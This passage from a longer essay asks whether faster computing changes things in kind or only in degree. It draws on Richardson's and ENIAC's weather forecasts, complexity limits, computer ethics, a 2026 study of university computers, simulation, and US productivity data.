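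A factory that doubles its speed makes twice as many shoes, which is only a difference in amount. A difference in speed can become a difference in kind when something must be done before another event, which sets a deadline. For example, a doctor who diagnoses a disease before it becomes life-threatening has done something that a slower doctor could not do, however many patients the slower doctor saw. Deadlines are the clearest source of threshold effects, in which the outcome changes greatly when a quantity such as speed passes a certain value.

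### Richardson's race with the weather

A weather forecast is useful only if it is finished before the weather arrives, and the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson's calculation took far too long for that. During the First World War he drove an ambulance in France, and between journeys he calculated by hand how the pressure and wind at two points would change over six hours, starting from observations for the morning of 20 May 1910.

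He later wrote that this had taken him the best part of six weeks, and the Met Office's *Celebrating 100 years of scientific forecasting* gives a similar figure. Peter Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, doubted it. Richardson had also written that 32 people, each working ten times as fast as he did, would need three hours for the job. That makes 32 × 3 × 10 = 960 hours for Richardson alone, or 40 days of work without a break. Lynch thinks he more likely worked ten hours a week for about two years. The NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages* notes that a six-hour forecast is not much use if it takes weeks to produce. Even 40 days of nonstop work would have been 160 times as long as the six hours the forecast covered.

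Richardson knew this, and in 1922 he worked out how many human computers it would take to keep up with the weather. He described the result as a fantasy, in a passage that the École normale supérieure in Paris reproduces under the title *Lewis Fry Richardson*. In it, an enormous round theatre has a map of the world painted on its walls. The computers sit at the places on the map whose weather they calculate, each responsible for one equation or part of one, and small illuminated signs show their latest numbers to their neighbours. The man in charge shines a rosy light from a central pulpit on any region getting ahead and a blue light on any falling behind.

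Richardson put the theatre's staff at 64,000. Lynch found that this would cover only the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The whole globe needs 6,400 pairs of grid squares with 32 people to each pair, or 204,800 people, just to keep pace with the weather. To calculate five times as fast, which would leave some time to use the forecast, the theatre would need more than a million people.

A crowd can help with a weather forecast in a way it could not with a single shell trajectory. The next value at each point depends on the present values at that point and its neighbours, so people can work on every point at once. Only the time steps have to be done in order. In principle, Richardson could therefore have met his deadline by increasing throughput alone.

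Richardson needed more than speed to produce a useful forecast. His calculation gave a pressure change of 145 hectopascals in six hours, according to Donner, Schubert and Somerville's *The Development of Atmospheric General Circulation Models*. That is about a seventh of the normal pressure at sea level, and far larger than any six-hour change in real weather. Lynch considers the method sound and blames the starting data, which were patchy and out of balance.

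### ENIAC draws level

In March 1950 five meteorologists arrived in Aberdeen, Maryland, where the Army kept ENIAC, and worked there for 33 days and nights, producing four 24-hour forecasts. Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann (1950) reported in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* that each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so they were "just able to keep pace with the weather".

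They had made the problem much easier than Richardson's. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single layer and covered only part of the northern hemisphere, with points 736 kilometres apart. Jule Charney had also found a way to remove fast waves, which have little to do with the weather, from the equations. A calculation that includes these waves breaks down unless its time steps are very short. Charney and colleagues reckoned that they would have needed steps of 15 minutes or less, and so nearly 100 steps for a day. Without the waves, steps of one, two and three hours gave practically the same results, so a day could take as few as eight steps.

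John von Neumann estimated that one person would have needed five years to do ENIAC's calculations by hand, or 10,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If he meant all four forecasts, about a hundred people working at any one time could have kept up with the weather. If he meant just one, it would have taken about 400. A large almanac office might have managed it. A simpler model, rather than ENIAC's speed, therefore accounts for much of the difference between Richardson's theatre and a practical forecast.

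ENIAC spent most of the 24 hours on work other than arithmetic. Each forecast required about 250,000 multiplications and divisions. At 360 multiplications a second, ENIAC could do that many multiplications in about 12 minutes. Divisions took longer, and there were also additions, but Charney and colleagues said that much of the day went on reading, printing, sorting and merging punched cards, about 100,000 of them for the four forecasts. Handling the cards was a bottleneck, a slow but necessary step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

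Two years later von Neumann's new computer at Princeton, which didn't need the cards, made the same forecast in five minutes. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch (2008) repeated the forecast on a laptop, where the main part of the program ran in about 30 milliseconds. The table shows how much of the day was left when each machine finished, ignoring the time needed to collect observations and send out the forecast.

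| Machine | Time to compute a 24-hour forecast | Time left before the 24 hours are up |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1950 | about 24 hours | none |
| Princeton computer, 1952 | 5 minutes | 23 hours 55 minutes |
| IBM desktop computer, 1970s | about an hour | 23 hours |
| Laptop, 2000s | 0.03 seconds | almost exactly 24 hours |

The Princeton machine was 288 times as fast as ENIAC at this job, which turned a demonstration into something a forecaster could use. The laptop was another 10,000 times as fast, but it added less than five minutes of warning. In *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, Lynch and Lynch later produced the same forecast on a Nokia mobile phone in under a second, which showed how far computers had come but did not make the forecast more useful.

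The forecasts also had to be good enough to use. When Lynch compared the four repeated forecasts with reconstructed weather records, only one had a clearly smaller average error than a forecast of no change. Three did substantially better than the no-change forecast at predicting differences in pressure from place to place, which matter more to meteorologists. The forecasts were encouraging enough that computer forecasting entered regular use within about five years.

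### Beyond the threshold

Sandberg gives several other examples in which computers became useful rather suddenly. A car's airbag control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. Special-purpose electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. Faster chips since then have mostly made the decision more sophisticated, and Sandberg thinks better sensors may have contributed more.

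In Japan, an early warning system stops trains before the shaking from an earthquake reaches them. It works because a radio or cable signal travels far faster than the damaging waves, which move at a few kilometres a second. A train 100 kilometres away may have about half a minute of warning. A computer that took a minute to analyse the first tremors would be useless, one that took a second would be very useful, and one that took a millisecond would be hardly any better.

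Car navigation has a softer deadline. Drivers take minutes to plan a trip, so a computer that does it in less than a minute is good enough. Computers of the 1990s were already that fast, and further increases in speed only made navigation more convenient.

Sandberg concludes from such cases that the big change comes when a computer overtakes some human or mechanical process, and that later gains matter less. His examples support this well, but they are all tasks of a fixed size. Forecasters used extra speed to add detail, rather than just to run the 1950 model faster. Halving the distance between points requires four times as many points in each layer and, to keep the calculation stable, about twice as many time steps, so the work goes up about eightfold. A machine 10,000 times as fast as the Princeton computer could therefore place points about 34 kilometres apart instead of 736 and still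 finish in five minutes. Each finer grid has its own threshold, so computers can keep passing new thresholds as they get faster.

Secrets also have a deadline, but their owners want code-breakers to miss it. The code has to hold only until the information stops mattering. Sandberg notes that secrets also leak through gossip and espionage. A computer that could break the code in 50 years instead of 500 makes no difference if someone is likely to reveal the secret within ten.

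In weather forecasting, everyone knew beforehand which deadline a faster machine had to meet, but people often recognise a threshold only after they have passed it. Mark Hill, a computer architect, writes in the National Research Council's *Computer Science* (2004) that he and his colleagues used large computers for decades without foreseeing the spreadsheet. He would be surprised if another tenfold gain in performance for the money did not lead to a disruptive new use. His prediction is close to Hamming's rule and has the same weakness, because without a specific use or date it is hard to prove wrong. Still, his point explains why lists of known deadlines are likely to understate what speed makes possible.

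### What speed cannot buy

No gain in speed changes what computers can compute in principle. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that calculates the way a person does with a notebook. It reads, writes and erases symbols, turns pages, and keeps a limited amount of information outside the notebook. In another essay in the National Research Council's volume, Jon Kleinberg and Christos Papadimitriou explain why computer scientists believe that such a machine, with enough pages, can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. A clerk with unlimited paper and time could therefore carry out every calculation that LineShine does.

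Some problems cannot be solved by any program, however fast it runs. Suppose we had a program that could tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop. We could number all programs and write a new one, X, which takes a number n and uses the first program to check whether program n stops when its input is n. If it does, X runs forever, and if it doesn't, X stops. But X has a number too, and when given that number as input, X would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the program we supposed cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how long any step takes, so a faster computer would not help.

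The limits on problems that computers can solve in principle are more interesting here, because speed does help with those, by very different amounts. Suppose a machine becomes a million times as fast and we let it run for as long as before. How much larger a problem can it solve? If the work grows as n², where n is the number of items, the new size has to satisfy

(new n)² = 1,000,000 × (old n)²

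so the new problem can be 1,000 times as large. If the work doubles with every extra item, the condition is 2^(new n) = 1,000,000 × 2^(old n), and the new problem can have only log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 more items. The last column of the table does the same for a speedup of 10²⁰, roughly LineShine's lead over a person with a pencil.

| How the work grows | A million times faster | 10²⁰ times faster |
|---|---|---|
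| n | 1,000,000 times as many items | 10²⁰ times as many |
| n² | 1,000 times as many | 10 billion times as many |
| n³ | 100 times as many | 4.6 million times as many |
| 2ⁿ | about 20 more items | about 66 more items |

The best-known hard case is the travelling salesman problem, in which we look for a route of no more than a given length through a set of cities. Kleinberg and Papadimitriou point out that 17 cities have 16 times as many possible routes as 16 cities. If computers double in speed every year and a half, someone who tries every route has to wait six years to add one city. A machine a million times as fast could handle four more cities.

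A long calculation of fixed size, by contrast, can finish sooner if we wait for better computers before starting it, as Gottbrath and colleagues showed in a 1999 analysis that Sandberg cites. With the same doubling time, a calculation that would take ten years on today's computers finishes soonest if we wait about 3.3 years, then run it for 2.2 years on a new machine.

A better method can do far more than a faster machine. Suppose a college has to pair up 60 students as roommates, and some pairs refuse to live together. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to form 30 pairs. If LineShine checked one per operation, it would need about 400 trillion years, some 30,000 times the age of the universe. In the 1960s Jack Edmonds found a method whose work grows roughly as n⁴, which for 60 students is about 13 million steps. ENIAC, with enough memory, could have finished in about three quarters of an hour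 if each step took one addition, and in three days if each took a hundred.

Nobody has found a comparable method for the travelling salesman, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This is less of a barrier in practice, because it applies only to methods that must solve every case exactly. Sandberg mentions that engineers designing circuits routinely solve a similarly hard logic problem with programs that fail on some inputs but work on the ones that matter. He also reports an estimate that better algorithms have often contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Hamming missed a gain of this kind with the fast Fourier transform.

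In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a physical limit on how fast hardware alone could make a computer. By Einstein's formula, a computer of mass m contains at most mc² of energy. In quantum mechanics, distinguishing one signal from another takes more energy when there is less time to do it. Dividing mc² by Planck's constant, which relates the energy to the time, gives a maximum of about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of computer. A computer at this limit would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang. Bremermann offered the limit as a conjecture, but Sandberg gives a later estimate by Seth Lloyd of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer, which is within a factor of three of Bremermann's figure for the same mass.

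Even computing at Bremermann's limit doesn't help much with problems where each added choice doubles the work. A computer with the mass of the Earth that ran at the limit for ten billion years could go through every combination of about 307 yes-or-no choices. LineShine could manage about 119 in the same time. A speedup of nearly 57 orders of magnitude therefore adds fewer than 190 choices. A picture made of 100 by 100 black or white squares involves 10,000. Bremermann concluded that, for problems of this sort, computers faster than those of 1962 would make little practical difference, and that progress would have to come from better methods. He was right about exhaustive search, but this would have been terrible advice for weather forecasting, where the work grows roughly as a cube.

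Complexity theory, the study of how the work grows with the size of the problem, also supports the idea that quantity can become quality. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the difference between 10 seconds and 20 is a matter for engineers, but that the gaps in his field are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind. One of his examples is the gap between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. Anyone can write the number down in a few minutes, but if the supercomputer LineShine had been counting since the beginning of the universe, it would have reached a number with only 36 digits. By this standard, the gap between a clerk and a supercomputer looks rather small next to the gap between a good method and a hopeless one, which is a difference in kind.

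### Do computers raise new moral problems?

Philosophers have similarly disputed whether computers raise moral problems unlike any before them. Walter Maner, who began teaching computer ethics in the 1970s, argued in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996) that they do. His test was whether we can find a satisfactory analogy that doesn't involve a computer. If we can't, we have to work out new principles instead of borrowing old ones. He based one of his cases on Dijkstra's point that a single wrong bit can have any effect at all.

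Maner counted speed as one of several properties, along with complexity and cheapness, that can make a moral problem unique. As an example, he discussed a fall in American share prices in 1986, which some analysts thought computer-assisted trading had made worse. Traders had long profited from small differences in price between markets, but computers let them watch for these differences constantly and act at once.

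The lack of a good analogy is weak evidence that a problem is new, because people may simply have failed to think of one. A bank run is a fairly good analogy in this case, since frightened depositors who all rush to withdraw their money can ruin a bank that none of them meant to harm. Computers leave less time to calm the depositors, which matters a great deal in practice, but the question of who is to blame for harm that many people cause together is the same.

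Deborah Johnson took roughly this position in her textbook *Computer Ethics* (1985), where she treated the moral problems of computing as new species of old problems, such as privacy, property and responsibility. On her view, speed mainly changes the scale on which people can do familiar things. Governments kept files on citizens long before computers. But a clerk who needs a minute per file would take more than eight working years to search a million of them, so nobody would order such a search without a strong reason. A computer can do it in seconds. Sandberg similarly observes that finding a person in real time is very different from finding them through a slow bureaucratic process. The amount of work had protected people's privacy without any law, and speed removed that protection. This is a clear threshold effect, but we can explain what is wrong with it using the idea of privacy people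 already had.

Johnson's comparison with biology allows for more novelty than it may seem to, because a new species can behave quite differently from its relatives. Another philosopher, James Moor, described how computers create "policy vacuums", situations in which people have to act before anyone has decided the rules. Sandberg expects faster computers to create more of these vacuums, because people will still need the same amount of time to think a problem through. These vacuums can be urgent whether or not the problems are unique.

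In *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics* (2002), Herman Tavani argued that computers could have unique features and raise moral problems without those problems being unique. So speed alone doesn't show that computers raise a new kind of moral problem, and anyone who thinks it does has to say which moral concept no longer applies at high speed. Tavani considered a case of cyberstalking, in which a man used the internet to pursue his victim. A stalker who can find an address in a second instead of a week does the same kind of wrong, although his victim may have a week less to get help.

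## Did fast calculation change science?

Scientists had a lot to gain from faster calculation, because many of them already spent much of their time on sums. If speed brought a new kind of change anywhere, it should have shown up early in their work. Stories like the one about weather forecasting are poor evidence of this, since people tell them precisely because the computer made a difference. In 2026 two economists at Northwestern University, Pedro Aldighieri and Franco Malpassi, tried to measure the effect across all the sciences.

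### Computers reach the universities

*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, an April 2026 working paper by Aldighieri and Malpassi, uses a list of 2,200 computers at 184 American universities, compiled mostly from old surveys. The first machines arrived in 1951, and by 1969 all 184 universities had one. Documents give the installation date for 74 percent of the machines. For the rest, the list uses the date of the first survey that mentions the machine, which may be somewhat late.

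Similar universities got computers at different times, partly because the machines were expensive. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million. New York University had one in November 1952, but the University of Chicago did not get one until May 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. About half of the machines were in computing centres that served the whole campus. It was hard to use another university's computer. Staff at Oregon State University could send work to a machine in Los Angeles, but they had to travel there to find the errors in their programs.

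Aldighieri and Malpassi also needed to know which subjects had needed more calculation than they could do before computers existed. They searched papers from 1940 to 1944 for terms such as "desk calculator", "slide rule" and "computed by hand". The share of papers with these terms predicts fairly well which subjects took up computers twenty years later. It accounts for 72 percent of the variation across 26 broad fields and 36 percent across 252 narrower ones.

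However, the measure partly captures how mathematical a subject was, because the list of terms also includes "differential equation" and "maximum likelihood". A mathematician who proved a theorem about differential equations would count as a heavy user of calculation without having calculated anything.

### Three differences at once

Aldighieri and Malpassi used a triple-difference design, which combines three comparisons: before and after a university got a computer, universities with and without one, and subjects that had relied heavily on calculation against subjects that hadn't. The first comparison isn't enough by itself because American science was growing quickly anyway. The second isn't either, because the universities that bought computers early may have been growing faster.

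Suppose two universities each publish 100 papers a year in calculation-heavy subjects and 100 in other subjects. One of them then installs a computer, and we count the papers at both again ten years later.

| Papers a year, ten years later | University with a computer | University still without one |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation-heavy subjects | 180 | 130 |
| Other subjects | 150 | 125 |
| Ratio | 1.20 | 1.04 |

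The estimated effect is 1.20 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.15, or 15 percent more papers. If the first university had received a large general grant, it would have published more in both kinds of subject, and the ratio between them would not have changed. If the government had greatly increased physics funding everywhere, the ratio would have risen at both universities.

The design does not rule out the possibility that a university decided to become strong in physics, and so hired physicists and bought them a computer. Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that the money for computers often came from donations and special equipment grants, not general research budgets. This weakens the objection, but they also found that the number of people publishing in calculation-heavy subjects rose relative to other subjects. Some of the extra papers may therefore have come from extra researchers, whether or not the computer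 attracted them.

### More papers and more citations

Researchers began mentioning computers in their papers almost as soon as their universities installed them. Ten years after installing its first computer, a university published about 25 more papers a year that mentioned one. Average annual output was 228 papers with searchable text.

In the physical sciences, calculation-heavy subjects gained about 15 percent in output and about 22 percent in citations per paper over ten years, relative to other subjects. In the social sciences, they gained about 10 percent in output and 32 percent in citations per paper. Aldighieri and Malpassi found no clear effect in the life and health sciences, where their measure of earlier calculation also poorly predicted who took up computers.

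These figures compare one group of subjects with another, so they would not include a benefit that reached every subject equally. Aldighieri and Malpassi estimated the total effect by looking at each subject separately. The table shows subjects near the 10th and the 90th percentile of reliance on calculation.

| Effect of a computer | Little calculation before 1945 | Much calculation before 1945 |
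|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | +17% | +31% |
| Citations per paper | +24% | +51% |

The first column is a little suspicious, because it's hard to see why a computer would raise output by 17 percent in subjects that had hardly calculated anything. Perhaps it helped in ways that the search terms miss, or perhaps universities tended to buy computers while they were expanding. The difference between the columns is more trustworthy. Dividing 1.31 by 1.17 gives a gain of 12 percent in papers, and dividing 1.51 by 1.24 gives 22 percent in citations, close to the triple-difference results. But both methods use the same data and the same list of terms, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

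The ten-year estimates also rest on fewer universities than the total of 184 suggests. All 184 had computers by 1969, so only those that installed one by about 1958 can be compared, ten years later, with universities that still had none. Very few were still without one by then, and those few may have been unusual.

Computers became roughly 100,000 times faster between 1945 and 1970, but the subjects best placed to benefit published only perhaps 15 percent more papers than the others. Scientists still had to think of problems, collect data and write up their results, and the computers of the 1960s did little of that for them. However, the number of papers is a poor guide to what is in them, since a paper with the first three-dimensional structure of a protein counts the same as one with a slightly better table of integrals.

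### What the papers contained

To see whether the work itself changed, Aldighieri and Malpassi used a language model to label the methods of 177,243 papers. They then trained a simpler program on those labels and used it to sort 268,887 papers from 1951 to 1969. After a university installed a computer, the share of its papers that were empirical fell, and the share about methods or simulation rose. The share of theory papers probably rose too, though this is less certain. The number of empirical papers still went up, and some researchers used computers to improve observation, for instance by analysing recordings of children's heart sounds to detect disease.

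Papers that mentioned a computer attracted about 20 percent more citations than comparable papers and were nearly 50 percent more likely to be among the top 1 percent in their subject. The comparison allows for the author, year, university and topic, but researchers may have saved the computer for their best ideas. Researchers who took up computers were already more productive than their colleagues.

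Papers that overturn a field tend to make people stop citing earlier work. By a standard measure of this effect, computer papers were no more disruptive than others, and patents didn't cite them more often. This is some evidence against the idea that the computer brought a difference in kind.

### Were scientists short of ideas or of calculation?

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that computers let scientists solve problems that had been held up by slow calculation rather than a lack of ideas. The gains came within years, mostly where people had been calculating by hand. If scientists had needed new ideas first, the gains should have taken decades, as they often do with general-purpose technologies (those used across the whole economy, such as electricity).

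The references in computer papers are also what we would expect if people were returning to old problems that they could finally solve. The oldest work cited in a computer paper was on average 1.3 years older than the oldest cited in other papers, although the typical reference in computer papers was slightly more recent. The oldest references had also been neglected for longer before other scientists took an interest in them.

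In slides for a talk in May 2026, Aldighieri and Malpassi give two good examples of fast calculation changing science. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that quantum mechanics supplied the laws of chemistry, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. From 1950, chemists solved approximate versions of them on computers. Crystallographers locate the atoms in a crystal by adding up a great many waves, which they could do by hand for small molecules but not for proteins. John Kendrew used EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge, to find the structure of the protein myoglobin, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1962.

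In their working paper, they call weather forecasting the clearest example. This seems wrong, because the first computer forecasts depended on Charney's new idea about the equations as well as a new machine.

The historian Jon Agar had studied the same question twenty years earlier in *What Difference Did Computers Make?* (2006), which compared several areas that took up computers early, including particle physics, crystallography, natural history and government administration. He argued that people tried to computerise their work only where they already had established routines for calculating, which computers then took over. Crystallographers, for instance, had been adding up waves with printed strips of cardboard since the 1930s.

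Agar's claim fits the strong link between calculation in the early 1940s and computer use in the 1960s. He would also have expected computers to spread slowly through the life sciences, where fewer people calculated. Aldighieri and Malpassi disagree with him about why the link exists. A subject that did a lot of calculation by hand had plenty of problems ready for a faster machine, and people who knew how to break a problem into steps, check the results and organise the work. Aldighieri and Malpassi credit the supply of problems, while Agar credits the people's skills. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting words in old papers.

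Speed may not always have been the computer's main advantage. Metropolis (1992), in *The Age of Computing*, recalls a contest that Richard Feynman held at Los Alamos during the war, between women with desk calculators and IBM's electromechanical machines. The women led at first, but as the day wore on they grew tired and made small errors, while the machines carried on as before and won. A university that installed a computer got speed, reliability and a staffed computing centre, so the gains in the working paper are the combined effect of all three.

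### Economists and their computers

Economics is a difficult case for the view that computing power determines what scientists do. Since about 1980, economists have turned from theory towards applied work with data, and many of them credit cheap computing. In a 2017 article, the historians of economics Roger Backhouse and Béatrice Cherrier argued that cheap computing was not a sufficient explanation. They accepted that applied economics could not have grown as it did without computers, and that computers changed economists' daily work. But the availability of computers doesn't explain why economists chose one use of them over another.

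*How the computer transformed economics. And didn't*, Cherrier's summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, gives some examples. In 1970 the builders of large statistical models of the whole economy were desperate for more computing power. They got it around 1980, but their models lost influence because of an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. He had argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. The study of how all markets reach equilibrium together, which also needed a lot of computing, lost influence too. Meanwhile economists increasingly favoured quasi-experiments, which compare people or places that a new policy happened to affect with others that it didn't. These need very little computing power. Aldighieri and Malpassi's study is a quasi-experiment, although they needed language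 models to read the papers.

This seems at first to contradict the 2026 findings. The economists most held back by slow calculation should have gained the most from faster machines, but some of them eventually lost out. Simulation became more common across the universities, but most economists still accept it only as an illustration or when they can't solve a problem any other way.

The difference in dates explains some of the conflict. Aldighieri and Malpassi's data stop around 1970, before the turn to applied work had got far. Their social sciences also include psychology and operations research, the mathematical study of planning. A method can attract papers and citations for a decade and then fall out of favour. Removing a bottleneck lets researchers do the work they had been waiting to do, but their colleagues may later stop trusting it.

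Economists ran into other bottlenecks. Daniel Suits wrote in 1962 that an IBM computer let economists use models of any size, "limited only by the available data". He meant this as good news, but the data were a serious limit. In 1948 Wassily Leontief had expected that a government could soon use ENIAC to work out what public works would get it out of a depression, but this didn't happen.

### Monte Carlo

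If computers did more than clear a backlog of calculations, we should find methods that hardly anyone used before computers. The Monte Carlo method is probably the best candidate. Stanislaw Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis helped develop it at Los Alamos in the 1940s to study how neutrons spread through material.

Suppose we want to know what fraction of neutrons get through a shield. A single equation for this may be too hard to solve, but it's easy to say what can happen to one neutron. It travels some distance, hits an atom, and then either bounces off in a new direction or is absorbed, each with a known probability. We pick a random number to decide each event and follow the neutron until it escapes or stops. Then we start again with another. After N neutrons, the fraction p that escaped is our estimate, and its typical error is

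√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

If a tenth of the neutrons get through, 100 trials give an answer of about 10 percent, with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.3 points takes 10,000 trials, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. A machine a million times as fast therefore gives an answer a thousand times as precise in the same time.

If each neutron takes 50 operations, a person with a desk calculator who needs 20 seconds per operation would spend about 2,800 hours on 10,000 neutrons, or well over a year of work. ENIAC could do 50 multiplications in about 0.14 seconds, so its arithmetic would take less than half an hour. A hundred people could divide up the neutrons and finish within a week, since each neutron is independent of the others, but they would have to start again for every new thickness of shield.

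Metropolis wrote that computer simulations of neutrons would have been impossible without the Monte Carlo method. The idea of random sampling was older. In 1908 William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, wrote the measurements of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffled them and drew 750 samples of four to check a formula he had already worked out with algebra. So Agar can point to an earlier practice even here. But fast machines made random sampling an ordinary way to get an answer in the first place, which is closer to a difference in kind than anything in the counts of papers.

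### Is simulation a new way of knowing?

Philosophers disagree about whether simulation also calls for new concepts. Some had argued that it needs a new account of evidence, or that it is a third kind of science between theory and experiment. In *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2009), Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied that such claims of novelty were overblown, because the problems simulation raises are mostly old problems about models. Someone who solves equations with a pencil also has to simplify them and ask whether the simplified version is still enough like the world.

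Paul Humphreys replied in the same issue of the journal *Synthese*, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*. He called a process opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps relevant to whether its result can be trusted. Some processes are opaque only because nobody has examined them, but simulations are often opaque in a stronger sense, because no human could follow all the steps. Humphreys thought this puts people in a new position, since they have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities.

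His argument depends on speed, and we can estimate when it began to apply. Someone who checked one operation every 20 seconds for 2,000 hours a year would check about 14 million in a 40-year career. The IBM 701, at 1,000 operations a second, performed that many in four hours. Each ENIAC forecast of 1950 took about 250,000 multiplications and divisions, which one person could have checked at the same rate in most of a year. So simulations passed beyond what one person could check in the early 1950s, and faster computers have since widened the gap.

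Frigg and Reiss could give two good replies. First, no single person followed every step of the calculations in an almanac office either, and the captains who used the tables followed none of the steps. Second, people don't need to follow every step if the steps are all alike. Someone who understands the rule for one neutron, and has tested the program that applies it, would learn little from following the ten-thousandth neutron.

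The comparison with the almanac office is limited, because people there worked through every step themselves. Scientists have to test a long simulation as a whole. They may run it on a case with a known answer, or repeat it with different time steps to see whether the result changes, as Charney's group did. These checks existed before computers, but people could also go through the sums again, which they can't do for a long simulation.

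Still, being able to follow every step of a calculation is only a limited safeguard. Richardson did every step of his forecast himself, and it was wildly wrong. He needed to know whether his numbers described the real atmosphere, which is the kind of question Frigg and Reiss had in mind. Humphreys seems right that opacity is new and that speed caused it, but opacity is one more difficulty among many older ones.

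Historians have had a similar argument about the laboratory. Ensmenger (2012) objected to treating the laboratory computer as just the most convenient tool for an unchanging task, because this ignores how much the daily work has changed.

### Hamming's forecast about experiments

Hamming made a more specific prediction about simulation than he did about computers in general. According to Stuff Nobody Cares About, an estimated 10 percent of the experiments at Bell Laboratories took place on computers in 1961, and Hamming predicted that the figure would one day reach 90 percent. This account gives no deadline, but in his 1997 book Hamming recalled telling the company's executives in the mid-to-late 1950s that this level would be reached "before I leave". He left in 1976, according to a blogger's *Book Review* (2023).

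Hamming believed he had been right. In the lecture *Simulation* (1995) he put the share at more than nine in ten, and in the book at between 90 and 99 percent. But he was judging his own forecast and gave no data in either place, and by then he seems to have been talking about science and engineering generally, not just Bell Laboratories.

The working paper offers a rough check on Hamming's starting point. Among the university papers from 1951 to 1969 that Aldighieri and Malpassi sorted, 1.1 percent were mainly simulation or other computational work and 31.1 percent were quantitative empirical studies. That is one computational paper for every 28 empirical ones, whereas Hamming estimated that Bell Laboratories ran one computer experiment for every nine in the laboratory. Either the universities were well behind Bell Laboratories, or the two figures count different things. The data don't cover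 industry and can't show whether Hamming was right about 1976.

Hamming's 90 percent forecast is hard to test, mainly because its meaning depends on what we count as an experiment. Once a program works, running it again with different numbers takes little work, so an engineer may try 99 designs on the computer and build only the hundredth. If each run counts as an experiment, 99 percent of them took place on the computer and Hamming's figure is easy to believe, but the share could be far lower if we count papers, money or months of work instead. Either way, he was almost certainly right that simulation would grow enormously.

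Hamming said simulation was growing because it is cheaper and faster than laboratory experiments, is often better, and can do things that no laboratory can. He also worried that scientists would look at nature too little, like the medieval scholars who looked up answers in Aristotle. But in the 1950s and 1960s, at least, the number of empirical papers kept rising even as their share fell.

He first encountered simulation at Los Alamos, where nobody could test an atomic bomb on a small scale because a lump of material either reaches critical mass or it doesn't. He and his colleagues used IBM accounting machines to compare one design after another, then tested the one they chose in the New Mexico desert.

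## Did the economy change as much as calculation did?

Scientists are only a small part of the workforce. If fast calculation changed society at large, it should have affected how much everyone else produces, and the United States has fairly good figures on that since the late 1940s. In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists have argued about the reason ever since.

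### What the statistics show

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, including capital such as machines, buildings and software. If an insurance company buys computers and each clerk then handles more policies, labour productivity rises, but TFP rises only if the extra output is more than we would expect from the extra capital.

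Labour productivity in American nonfarm business has grown 2.1 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). At that rate, an hour of work now produces about five times as much as it did then. Computing power rose roughly 200 billion-fold between 1948 and 2006, at the average rate Nordhaus found.

Labour productivity grew unevenly. It rose by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, according to *The Productivity Mystery*, a web page that collects the public data. The index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, implies growth of 1.6 percent a year from 1987 to 1995 and 3.1 percent from 1995 to 2004. Growth then fell to 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. It has been 2.2 percent a year since then, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity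 rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which cites the latest official release.

TFP followed a similar course. The figures up to 2018 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* (MFP is an older name for TFP). The last figure comes from a more recent Bureau release.

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1948–1960 | 1.7% |
| 1960–1973 | 2.0% |
| 1973–1981 | 0.0% |
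| 1981–1997 | 0.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7% |
| 2005–2018 | 0.4% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% |

Solow was right about the figures he had. Computers spread through American offices in the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity grew more slowly than it had when most firms had no computers. His remark became much less accurate within ten years. Output per hour rose by 32 percent between 1995 and 2004. At the earlier rate, it would have risen by about 15 percent. If computers caused all the difference, they made an hour of work about 15 percent more productive. At Nordhaus's average rate, computing power rose nearly sixtyfold over the same nine years.

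### The electric motor took forty years

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, suggested in 1990 that Solow hadn't waited long enough. His article "The Dynamo and the Computer" compared computers with electric motors. Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't supply half of it until about 1920.

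A factory of the 1880s usually had one big steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the owner had to put the machines where the belts could reach them, often on several floors. When owners first bought electric motors, many used one to turn the old shaft and changed nothing else. This saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that often required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still made money. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

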